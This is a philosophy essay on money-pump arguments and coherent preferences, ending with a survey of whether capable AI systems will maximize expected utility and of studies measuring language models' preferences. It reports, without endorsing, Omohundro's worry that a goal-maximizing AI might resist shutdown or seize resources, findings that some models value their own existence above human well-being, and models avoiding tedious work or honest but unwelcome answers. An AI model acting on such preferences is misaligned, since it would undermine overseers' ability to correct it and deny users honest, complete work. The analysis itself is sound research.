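A tourist who pays to ride a scenic railway up a mountain and back ends up where he started, but he has not been money-pumped, because he wanted the ride. Mr. S. could similarly argue that having contract A when he could have had B is different, to him, from having A when he could have had C.

| Choice | What he takes | What he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A when he could have had B | B when he could have had A |
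| B or C | B when he could have had C | C when he could have had B |
| C or A | C when he could have had A | A when he could have had C |

There are now six outcomes instead of three, and none appears twice, so his preferences cannot form a loop. If we give a utility of 1 to everything he takes and 0 to everything he refuses, he maximizes utility every time. Gustafsson objected to Schick that the same method works for any choices. Carlsmith mentions a version in which utilities attach to entire histories of the world, so we can give 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to all the others.

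*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes two early complaints about redescribing outcomes to save the axioms. Howard Raiffa wrote in 1968 that with such flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints the theory becomes empty, both as a description of people and as a standard for them.

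Yet some redescriptions are obviously right. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a guest who can choose from three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one. When only the two smaller slices are on the plate, she takes the smallest. She thinks it rude to take the largest slice, which explains a change that would otherwise look inconsistent. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, since tea with a host who also serves cocaine is a different option.

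In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed a rule for distinguishing these cases from Mr. S.'s. Two outcomes are distinct if and only if some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses nearly the same rule, treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. Sen's guest passes this test because it is reasonable to care about manners, and Machina's mother passes if it is reasonable to care about fairness. Mr. S. fails if it is irrational to care, for its own sake, which other contract he could have had.

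Gustafsson considers an odd consequence of his rule. Suppose a woman can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If she has to be indifferent whenever she can't taste a difference, the rule implies that one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, but one is not the same as three. This is impossible because identity is transitive. He answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes noticeably different from three and two lumps don't.

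A redescription that passes the rule does not excuse every loop of preferences. Maurice's preferences about Rome, mountaineering and staying at home seemed to form a loop because, again, he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Gustafsson says that in a case like this, a person may reasonably care about the cowardice but not about the list of alternatives. Maurice's full ranking, from best to worst, is then staying at home without being a coward, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward. Suppose he has just come back from a harder climb, so nobody could think him a coward for resting. According to his ranking, he should now prefer staying at home to mountaineering. If he would still rather climb, his preferences form a loop again and a travel agent can money-pump him.

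So the rule leaves the test with some content, but only if we also judge what people may care about. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" in Broome's rule can have a thin or a thick sense. In the thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits with the person's other preferences and beliefs. In the thick sense, it also needs a justification. Mr. S.'s six outcomes in the table fit together, so only the thick sense excludes them, but decision theorists mostly work with the thin sense.

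Another rule, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss and trace to James Dreier, counts outcomes as different if the person actually has a preference between them. With this rule, the theorist doesn't have to tell people what to care about. But if Mr. S. sincerely minds which contract he turned down, he counts as coherent and the argument against him fails. We also can't easily check whether he minds. Nobody can offer him a choice between A when he could have had B and A when he could have had C, so we would have to take his word for it. Asking should work for the guest and her cake, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work for someone with the Allais preferences, who may not even follow the theorist's new description of her options.

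A common defence of those preferences appeals to regret. If Clara picks L2 and draws ticket 1, she has given up a certain million. If she picks L4 and draws ticket 1, she would probably have won nothing anyway. Once "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", independence no longer connects her two choices. Baccelli and Mongin object that this defence counts regret only where it supports the preferences, since Clara should also feel regret if she takes the sure million and then draws one of the ten tickets that would have paid five million. They add that the axiom now allows her choices but doesn't explain them. When they apply existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that they can keep the axiom or derive the Allais preferences, but not both.

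The judgement we need about Mr. S. is modest, and most people would probably accept it, but in ethics this kind of judgement is often disputed. Suppose the planner thinks that A+ is a worse world when she has refused Z, and a critic thinks that only welfare matters. They would have to settle whether refusing help matters in itself before either could say whether a dealer had money-pumped her.

### Coherent and terrible

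David Hume would not have accepted the thick sense of "rational". In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. If no preference is contrary to reason, then reason never requires indifference, so any difference between outcomes may count and nobody is ever incoherent. People who use money-pump arguments therefore have to be less permissive than Hume, though perhaps only slightly. A man with the preference Hume describes can still rank the options consistently, with nothing happening first, the end of the world second and the scratch last, so no dealer can use a money pump against him.

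Parfit described a stranger case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will be just as bad as on any other day. His preferences can still be coherent, because he satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory if he always prefers the option with the least expected pain on days other than Tuesday.

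In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street defended the man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. She distinguished two versions of his story. In one, his attitude changes when Tuesday arrives. He might pay on Monday to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then pay again just after midnight to move it back. He has lost two fees for nothing, but this isn't a money pump, because his preferences changed between the payments.

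In the other version, his preferences stay the same all week. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that, through a quirk of evolution, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. When we picture him in detail, he no longer seems so irrational, because the pain doesn't make him suffer in the ordinary way.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain, so he may be responding to how the pain feels rather than to the day. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday so that his detachment never starts. If Indy picks Wednesday,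 he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks sensible.

This seems right about Indy, but it doesn't show what mistake a man makes if he picks Tuesday. Here Chappell appeals to intuition. Parfit thought more could be said. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he held that we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we now care about it, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. On this view the man ignores a reason he would still have however his preferences were arranged. Parfit's complaint is thus about what the man prefers, and it would be the same if those preferences also formed a loop.

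Allan Gibbard gives a moral version of the problem. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who has no false beliefs and no conflicts among his values, and who values torturing children. The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), which explains Street's work, describes how three groups of philosophers respond to this example.

- Kantians think that he could not exist, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to some moral values, such as respect for human dignity.
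- Humeans think that he could exist, and that he could then have a reason to torture.
- Realists think that he could exist and that what he does would still be wrong.

Caligula can satisfy transitivity and all the other axioms by giving torture a high utility. Only Kantians think that a demand for coherence could rule out his values, and they need a much richer kind of coherence than the axioms require.

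Street is a Humean and accepts that Caligula might have a reason. She offers four replies to people who find this repugnant. First, hardly any real person would meet the conditions, since beliefs and values have to be in perfect harmony. Second, if we could imagine Caligula vividly enough, his reasons might come to seem less strange. Third, his having a reason doesn't give us one, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be within our rights to stop him. The last two replies seem to answer most of the objection. The second seems unlikely to help, because we would imagine the children more vividly too.

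Street's theory also gives coherence great authority. On her theory, something is a reason for me if my judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of my other judgements about reasons. But a person may judge, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, that some of their reasons would exist even if all their considered judgements denied it. If that judgement withstood scrutiny, Street's own method would lead to realism. She replies that it can't, because anyone who holds it must eventually ask how human minds, shaped by evolution, came to know truths that don't depend on them, and won't find a good answer. She may be right, but her argument is about evolution and knowledge, and many realists reject it.

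We can condemn Caligula without claiming that he is incoherent or appealing to independent moral truths. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, treats judgements about what people ought to do as something like plans, including plans for situations we will never be in. We can plan, for example, what to prefer if we were Brutus on the Ides of March. Thinking that Caligula ought not to torture anyone is then roughly planning not to torture anyone if we were Caligula, with his tastes. Anyone can make this plan, however coherent Caligula's values are. But Caligula has a coherent plan too, and Gibbard says that his account leaves room for any coherent answer to moral questions, of which there are many.

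Defenders of money pumps can fairly answer that they only claimed coherence was necessary for good values, not sufficient. They can also borrow Street's point about real people. Actual tyrants often love their families, resent cruelty to themselves and believe false things, so their values may contain conflicts that a critic can use. But an emperor who enjoys torture and also pities his victims can remove the conflict either by giving up torture or by training himself out of pity.

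### Where to break the loop

Suppose the planner has decided to stop having circular preferences, whatever the consequences for her. She prefers the small utopia (A) to the huge population of barely worthwhile lives (B), and B to the unequal world in which the original thousand are slightly better off and a million poor people also exist (C), but she also prefers C to A. She can keep any two of these preferences by reversing the third, and each of the three resulting rankings would lead her to choose differently.

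| Options | If she ranks A ≻ B ≻ C | If she ranks B ≻ C ≻ A | If she ranks C ≻ A ≻ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A |
| B or C | B | B | C |
| C or A | A | C | C |
| All three | A | B | C |

If her ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, she would not add the million people to a utopia, but would share everything equally with them if they already existed. If it is B ≻ C ≻ A, she would add them and then share. If it is C ≻ A ≻ B, she would add them and leave them poor. Any two of these rankings order only one of the three pairs the same way.

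There are also less tidy repairs. Three options have thirteen complete and transitive rankings, if we allow ties. The only one that reverses none of her preferences is indifference between all three worlds, which gives up everything she cared about in the comparison. If she tries to be conservative by keeping the judgements she examines first, she will give up whichever one she happens to examine last.

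A better suggestion is that she should give up her weakest preference. We could measure a preference's strength by how much worse the preferred option could get before she stopped preferring it. Perhaps she would still prefer the utopia to B if everyone's welfare in it fell from 100 to 10, but would stop preferring C to A if the original thousand were even slightly worse off than in A. Then she should drop C ≻ A and keep her preference for the utopia. This would be a sensible way for Mr. S. to decide, since he is weighing rank against salary.

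But she may not have much confidence in a strong preference. She may think that A, the utopia, is enormously better than B while suspecting that she can't really imagine a million lives. And she may think that C is only a little better than A but feel sure of it, because everyone who was there before gains and the newcomers are glad to be alive. She would keep A ≻ B if she went by strength and C ≻ A if she went by confidence. Either method would let her satisfy transitivity, so she would need a further view about her own reliability to say which is better.

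Gibbard discusses a case from the economist Richard Zeckhauser in which the options are clearer but people still have to give up something they find obvious. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol. In one version it holds one bullet, and in the other it holds four. In each, you can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet, which cuts the risk of death from 1/6 to zero, than to remove one of four, which cuts it from 4/6 to 3/6.

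Orthodox decision theory implies that you should pay more to remove one bullet from a pistol that holds four than to remove the only bullet from a pistol that holds one. Imagine a game with two stages. You first play with three bullets and can't pay to remove any. If you survive, you play again with two bullets, but you can pay to remove both. If you don't pay, your chance of surviving both stages is 1/2 × 4/6 = 1/3, the same as with four bullets. If you pay, it is 1/2, the same as with three. So planning to pay in the second stage gives you the same chances as paying to remove one bullet out of four. And it is surely worth more to empty a pistol that holds two bullets than one that holds one.

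The argument relies on several claims that Gibbard finds very intuitive:

- Removing two bullets is worth more than removing one, if either way you empty the pistol.
- All that matters is your chance of survival and how poor you will be if you survive.
- It makes no difference whether you decide what to pay before the first stage or after surviving it.

Together, these claims conflict with the common answer about the four bullets. Gibbard gives up the common answer because he thinks giving up any of the claims would be more counterintuitive. He says that defending this would take a long argument and that experts disagree. Someone who sides with Buchak or Machina might give up the claim about timing instead.

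### Fitting judgements together

Gibbard is comparing how much intuitive support he would lose with each way out. John Rawls turned this kind of comparison into a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. We begin with considered judgements, the ones we make with some confidence when we are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. We then look for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we find less credible, and we continue until we don't want to change anything else.

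According to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for logic in 1955, before it had that name. He thought we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with the inferences we accept. He admitted that this looks circular but considered the circularity harmless, because the agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either could have.

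This is a different kind of coherence from the kind that money pumps test. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* observes that a moral theory can have a perfectly coherent structure without producing a single verdict that anyone finds attractive. Utilitarianism has a coherent structure because one principle resolves every conflict within the theory. In reflective equilibrium, a theory must also fit what we already believe, so the result depends heavily on what we start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view on which any opinion may enter the process, whether firm or tentative, particular or general, so Caligula's opinions may enter too.

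Richard Brandt objected that making our initial judgements fit together merely reshuffles our prejudices. If the judgements have no credibility to begin with, he argued, coherence can't give them any.

Brandt's point is easiest to see with witnesses. Suppose that one of ten suspects committed a burglary, and two witnesses who have never met both name the same man. If each of them was guessing at random, the chance that he is guilty is still 10%. But suppose each witness has a 30% chance of naming the burglar and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. The first witness then raises the chance to 30%, and the second raises it to about 62%, since

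(0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × (0.7/9)²) ≈ 0.62

Agreement among witnesses can make their reports much more credible, but only if the reports had some credibility to begin with. It also counts for less if the witnesses are not independent. If the second witness just copied the first, the chance stays at 30%. Most people got their moral judgements from the same few parents, teachers and books, so we should not be too impressed when those judgements agree.

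Coherentists deny that moral judgements need justification from any source other than coherence. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, argues that the intuitions which survive the process are credible because they contribute to the coherence of a person's beliefs as a whole. On this view, we can check a moral judgement only against other judgements and beliefs, so it is unlike a witness's account of a burglary, which we can check against what happened. But Caligula's fondness for torture may contribute a good deal to the coherence of his outlook. A coherentist can reply that the theory is about justification and not truth, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws, so Caligula might be justified in his beliefs and still be wrong. This reply is consistent, but a coherentist who gives it concedes that coherence doesn't show whose values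 are correct.

Other defenders of the method accept part of what Brandt wanted. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of our final commitments have some credibility independent of how well they fit together. Jeff McMahan treats intuitions as revisable foundations for moral belief. All three then need to explain where the independent credibility comes from.

Gibbard has a partial answer. Someone deciding whether to smoke may count the chance of suffering against it and be unable to give a further reason. Gibbard calls such a judgement an intuition. Nobody can plan over time without relying on earlier conclusions that they are not now rethinking, and that means giving some weight to the fact that they once found something obvious. So anyone who plans has to trust some intuitions to some extent, but the trust has to be limited because intuitions conflict, as they do about the four bullets.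 This seems a good reason not to start from nothing, though it applies to Caligula too, since he also makes plans.

Street uses the variety of coherent values to argue against realists, who hold that moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, she argues, each coherent set of values is like a lottery ticket. Caligula and a person who lives only to count blades of grass hold tickets too, and we have no better grounds than they do for thinking that ours has won. Chappell replies in *Moral Lottery* (2011) that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how a lottery works, and we have no comparable knowledge that would justify giving equal odds to every possible set of values. We may think from the outset that torture is far more likely to be bad than good.

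In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell adds that the realist has support from wide reflective equilibrium, a version of the method that also considers our background theories, such as what we know about the origins of our judgements. He is right that there is no neutral way to set the odds that our values are correct. But Caligula can also set the odds using his own values, and he will conclude that his are correct. If we are entitled to more confidence than he is, it must be because our starting points are better, not because only ours fit together.

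### Plans that nobody can carry out

Carlsmith thinks that philosophy makes plenty of progress, but that much of it consists of showing that we can't have all of x, y and z. Gibbard's account of plans helps make this precise. An inconsistent set of beliefs includes at least one that is false, while an incoherent set of plans is flawed, to a first approximation, because nobody can carry them all out. A man who plans to be both in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya today will have to abandon at least one of those plans.

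Many plans concern situations that will never arise, such as being forced to play Russian roulette, so Gibbard asks whether a set of plans would fit into a complete plan for living, one that covers every possible situation. The planner's three preferences do fit into such a plan on their own. The Upfront Money Pump shows that they no longer fit if she also commits to deciding each offer only by what she can still get, and to never knowingly paying for something she could keep for free. Whatever she plans to do about the department head's three offers, she will break at least one of these commitments or act against one of her preferences. This result assumes that she would keep each preference even if acting on it had a small cost, and that she foresees her own choices.

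People who disagree about money pumps mostly disagree about which of the three preferences or two commitments to give up. Gustafsson gives up one of the preferences, a resolute chooser stops considering only the options still open, and someone who doesn't mind the fee pays it. A person could follow any of these plans. Anyone who defends a moral theory that includes all three preferences and both commitments has to say which part they would abandon when the offers come, because no one could act on all of them.

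## Will capable AI systems have coherent preferences?

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires coherent preferences. Someone could agree with him and still expect most agents to be incoherent. Some writers on artificial intelligence, however, predict that sufficiently capable AI systems will have coherent preferences, because incoherent preferences waste resources. If they are right, we can use the mathematics of choice to learn something about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

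### From a requirement to a prediction

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, asked what would become of an AI system that could understand and rewrite itself. He thought it would be hard to show that a system with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms, but easier to show that breaking an axiom creates a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that uses up the system's resources without any benefit by its own standards. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in a loop between them, even if no one profits.

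Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems, whatever their original design, would end up maximizing expected utility, because they would look for their vulnerabilities in advance. Evolution, by contrast, only corrects mistakes in situations that animals meet. Omohundro recalled a bird that took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at the bumper for hours, returning every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, evolution would have removed the habit.

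This worried him because more resources help with almost any goal, and an agent that is switched off usually can't achieve its goal. A program that maximizes the number of chess games it wins might therefore resist being shut down, or try to build a spaceship to collect more matter and energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave a longer version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. His options include a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100 people. If no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently, though this holds only roughly when some options are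 too big for the budget. So if he does his job well, he acts as though he had put a price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't see a powerful machine making circular, self-defeating choices, expected utility theory is the obvious first guess about how it will look to us. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that we might not notice the mistakes of a machine much smarter than we are.

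One of his demonstrations uses a version of Allais's lotteries. A coin toss decides whether you get nothing or play a game. With a switch set to A, the game gives you $1 million for certain, and with it set to B, a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, you prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. After you win the toss, you would rather have the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back.

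But someone who looked ahead would know that she was going to move the switch back, so she wouldn't pay the first penny. She would keep both her money and her Allais preferences. Gustafsson's pump exploits people like her by charging a fee before the draw, and his argument requires only that somebody could make such an offer. That isn't enough to predict that AI systems will have coherent preferences, because a system may never meet the offer that would exploit it.

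The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

### What the theorems prove

People who make this argument often say that "coherence theorems" establish the first premise. In 2023 Thornley objected that there are no such theorems. He went through the results that writers usually cite and found that none has the premise as its conclusion.

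| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, for lotteries with given probabilities | Some set of utilities represents the agent as maximizing expected utility |
| Savage | A similar list of axioms, but no given probabilities | The agent's preferences determine both probabilities and utilities that represent it in this way |
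| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over results | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero |

Unlike the first two theorems, the third refers to losses. Yudkowsky thinks it is the real argument for expected utility, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has to choose a route before it knows whether a bridge is open. The northern route delivers 10 parcels if the bridge is open and none if it is closed, the southern route does the reverse, and the ferry delivers 4 either way. Tossing a coin between north and south delivers 5 parcels on average whether or not the bridge is open, so the ferry is dominated. The ferry also fails to maximize expected deliveries, whatever the probability p that the bridge is open. The northern route delivers 10p parcels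 on average and the southern route 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is 5 or more.

The example assumes that only parcels matter, so any two results are comparable. If the robot also had to consider pedestrian safety, and had a preferential gap between some deliveries and some risks, the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the three moves together would be a money pump.

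Thornley accepted this as a theorem but pointed out that it only rules out loops. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. He and Shah eventually agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. They still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake, because Shah thinks an informal statement of a theorem needn't list every assumption.

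The missing assumption matters a good deal for the prediction, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow Thornley's policy of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has turned down. No money pump for completeness will then work on it, so a capable system could avoid these losses without filling in its gaps. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms don't apply to such a system either, since they assume completeness.

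The main reply is that such a system may still look like a maximizer from outside, as Patricia would once she had turned down enough options. On this view, decision theory is about behaviour, and it makes no difference whether the system started with a complete ranking or formed one as it made choices.

Thornley answers that we can't predict behaviour this way until we say what the preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays $1 each time to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it has wasted $3 and we should expect it to change, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may have got exactly what it wanted. Once we settle that it cares about flavours, we can also find gaps in its preferences by watching what it chooses after turning down different options.

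Some defenders of the outside view suggest measuring the length of the utility function needed to describe a system. A function that has to mention the whole history of the universe is so cumbersome that we should look for another way to predict the system. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help their argument. If a system has gaps in its preferences, and only a very long utility function fits its behavior, the natural conclusion is that expected utility theory models that system poorly. The system may still be very good at getting what it prefers.

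### Maximizers that do nothing much

Even if money-pump arguments succeeded, the coherence they establish might be harmless. In 2018 Shah pointed out that if utilities can attach to whole histories, even a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So an agent can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed, and we can't infer from coherence alone that a machine will gather resources or resist being switched off.

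Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but doubts that this matters much, because coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that a system that looks coherent from outside can be incoherent inside, and so still be under pressure to change.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. The program may have been aiming at this sequence. But if it prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, then both the program and the people who made it have a reason to correct it.

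She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same, but we should expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace thinks that systems which correct themselves will mostly end up with preferences close to the ones they started with. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start preferring some intricate sequence of trades, or twitching. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively.

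This seems a good answer to Shah, as long as the system has something like preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what these would be, and that she is assuming an incoherent creature would want to reform. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent.

Some defenders of the prediction argue instead that training pushes systems toward coherent preferences. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results and so strengthens whatever behaviour produced them. If the reward depends on later outcomes, a strategy that keeps returning to where it started will score badly. Training would also tend to remove any preference for circular trades themselves, since making them earns no reward. This is a plausible reason to expect systems to have preferences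 about outcomes, but it depends on what developers choose to reward, which cannot be derived from any theorem about coherence.

### Is it worth avoiding every money pump?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the whole argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems roughly as capable as humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model what these systems do, though he doesn't defend this in detail. His first objection is that there is no true money pump for continuity.

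Suppose a system assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It will pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of such suffering, however tiny. A swindler might try to get £100 out of it by promising something of infinite value, but the system would ask whether this was the best use of £100, given that the swindler is probably lying. So it isn't clear that violating continuity would leave the system worse off in practice.

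Bales's more important objection is to the premise that advanced systems will avoid exploitation. The argument for this premise is that human effort, market competition and AI itself will push these systems strongly toward competence, and that exploitable systems are less competent. But company boards are also under heavy pressure to decide well, and many vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. Presumably circular preferences do boards little harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

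An exploitable system loses nothing unless somebody exploits it. The exploiter has to know the system's preferences and be able to supply what it wants. Someone who wants to take advantage of a system can also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

Coherence also has disadvantages. Making a system's preferences fit the axioms takes work that could instead go into teaching it about finance, for example. If the system distinguishes finely between states of the world, finding the choice with the highest expected utility takes an impractical amount of computation, though it could use a cruder description or approximate the answer.

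An AI system with cyclic preferences faces a problem when it trains its own successor. Suppose the first system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to change at least one of these, so suppose the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the first system would regard as paying to make things worse. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such loops because they are wasteful, but this system may consider removing the loop more wasteful than keeping it. It is in much the same position as the planner, who cared more about her three judgements than about the fee.

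Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will lead AI systems to maximize expected utility more closely, mostly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He thinks we can learn little even from this unless we also know something about their goals. If we knew that, we might be able to predict their behaviour without expected utility theory.

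### What language models choose

Researchers can test part of the prediction on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models using a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented the options in both orders and combined the answers.

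They then looked for utilities that fitted these answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for answers that differ from one occasion to the next. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities match its answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

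The fit improved and loops became rarer as models became larger. For the largest models, loops appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. Random answers would produce loops in 25% of them, so this is strong evidence of transitivity, at least in the models' stated preferences.

The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively a model chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. But completeness allows indifference, so a model that was indifferent between all options would still be complete. A model that always answered "A" would also look indifferent when shown the options in both orders, so some of the increase in decisiveness may come from larger models being less affected by the order. The test also can't detect a preferential gap, because the only permitted answers are "A" and "B".

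Some of these preferences were worrying. Mazeika and colleagues report that models in some cases valued their own existence above human well-being, and in others were hostile to particular people. They also found political biases, which they reduced by retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly.

More recent models also pass this kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and the models passed checks for transitivity. But the paper also reports that what a model says it prefers may not work as an incentive when it is given a task.

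A good average fit can also hide odd failures. For example, a model might prefer saving ten people to some fixed alternative, yet prefer that alternative to saving a hundred. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a design suited to finding such cases. Models compare graded versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative. Some models reason about the question first, and others answer without reasoning.

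*Mind the Gap* (2026) challenges the forced choice. When 24 models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends". So the earlier method may have made a great deal of indifference or indecision look like a complete ranking.

This doesn't prove that the models have preferential gaps, because "Depends" may just mean that the question left out something important. A gap would be more likely if a model still answered "Depends" after one option was made slightly better, as in the test with Patricia's two careers.

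Researchers can also avoid relying on what models say by making them act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work. They favoured tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely, which Wang and colleagues call a preference for "leisure". They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

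The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found in stated preferences also appears when models have to do the work. This agrees with the prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent, but it doesn't specifically support Omohundro's explanation that systems will notice that loops waste resources and remove them. Wang and colleagues say that training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found, including the one for leisure. More capable models may just be better at giving the same answer to the same question, whether or not an inconsistent answer would waste resources. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether loops disappear faster where they waste more resources.
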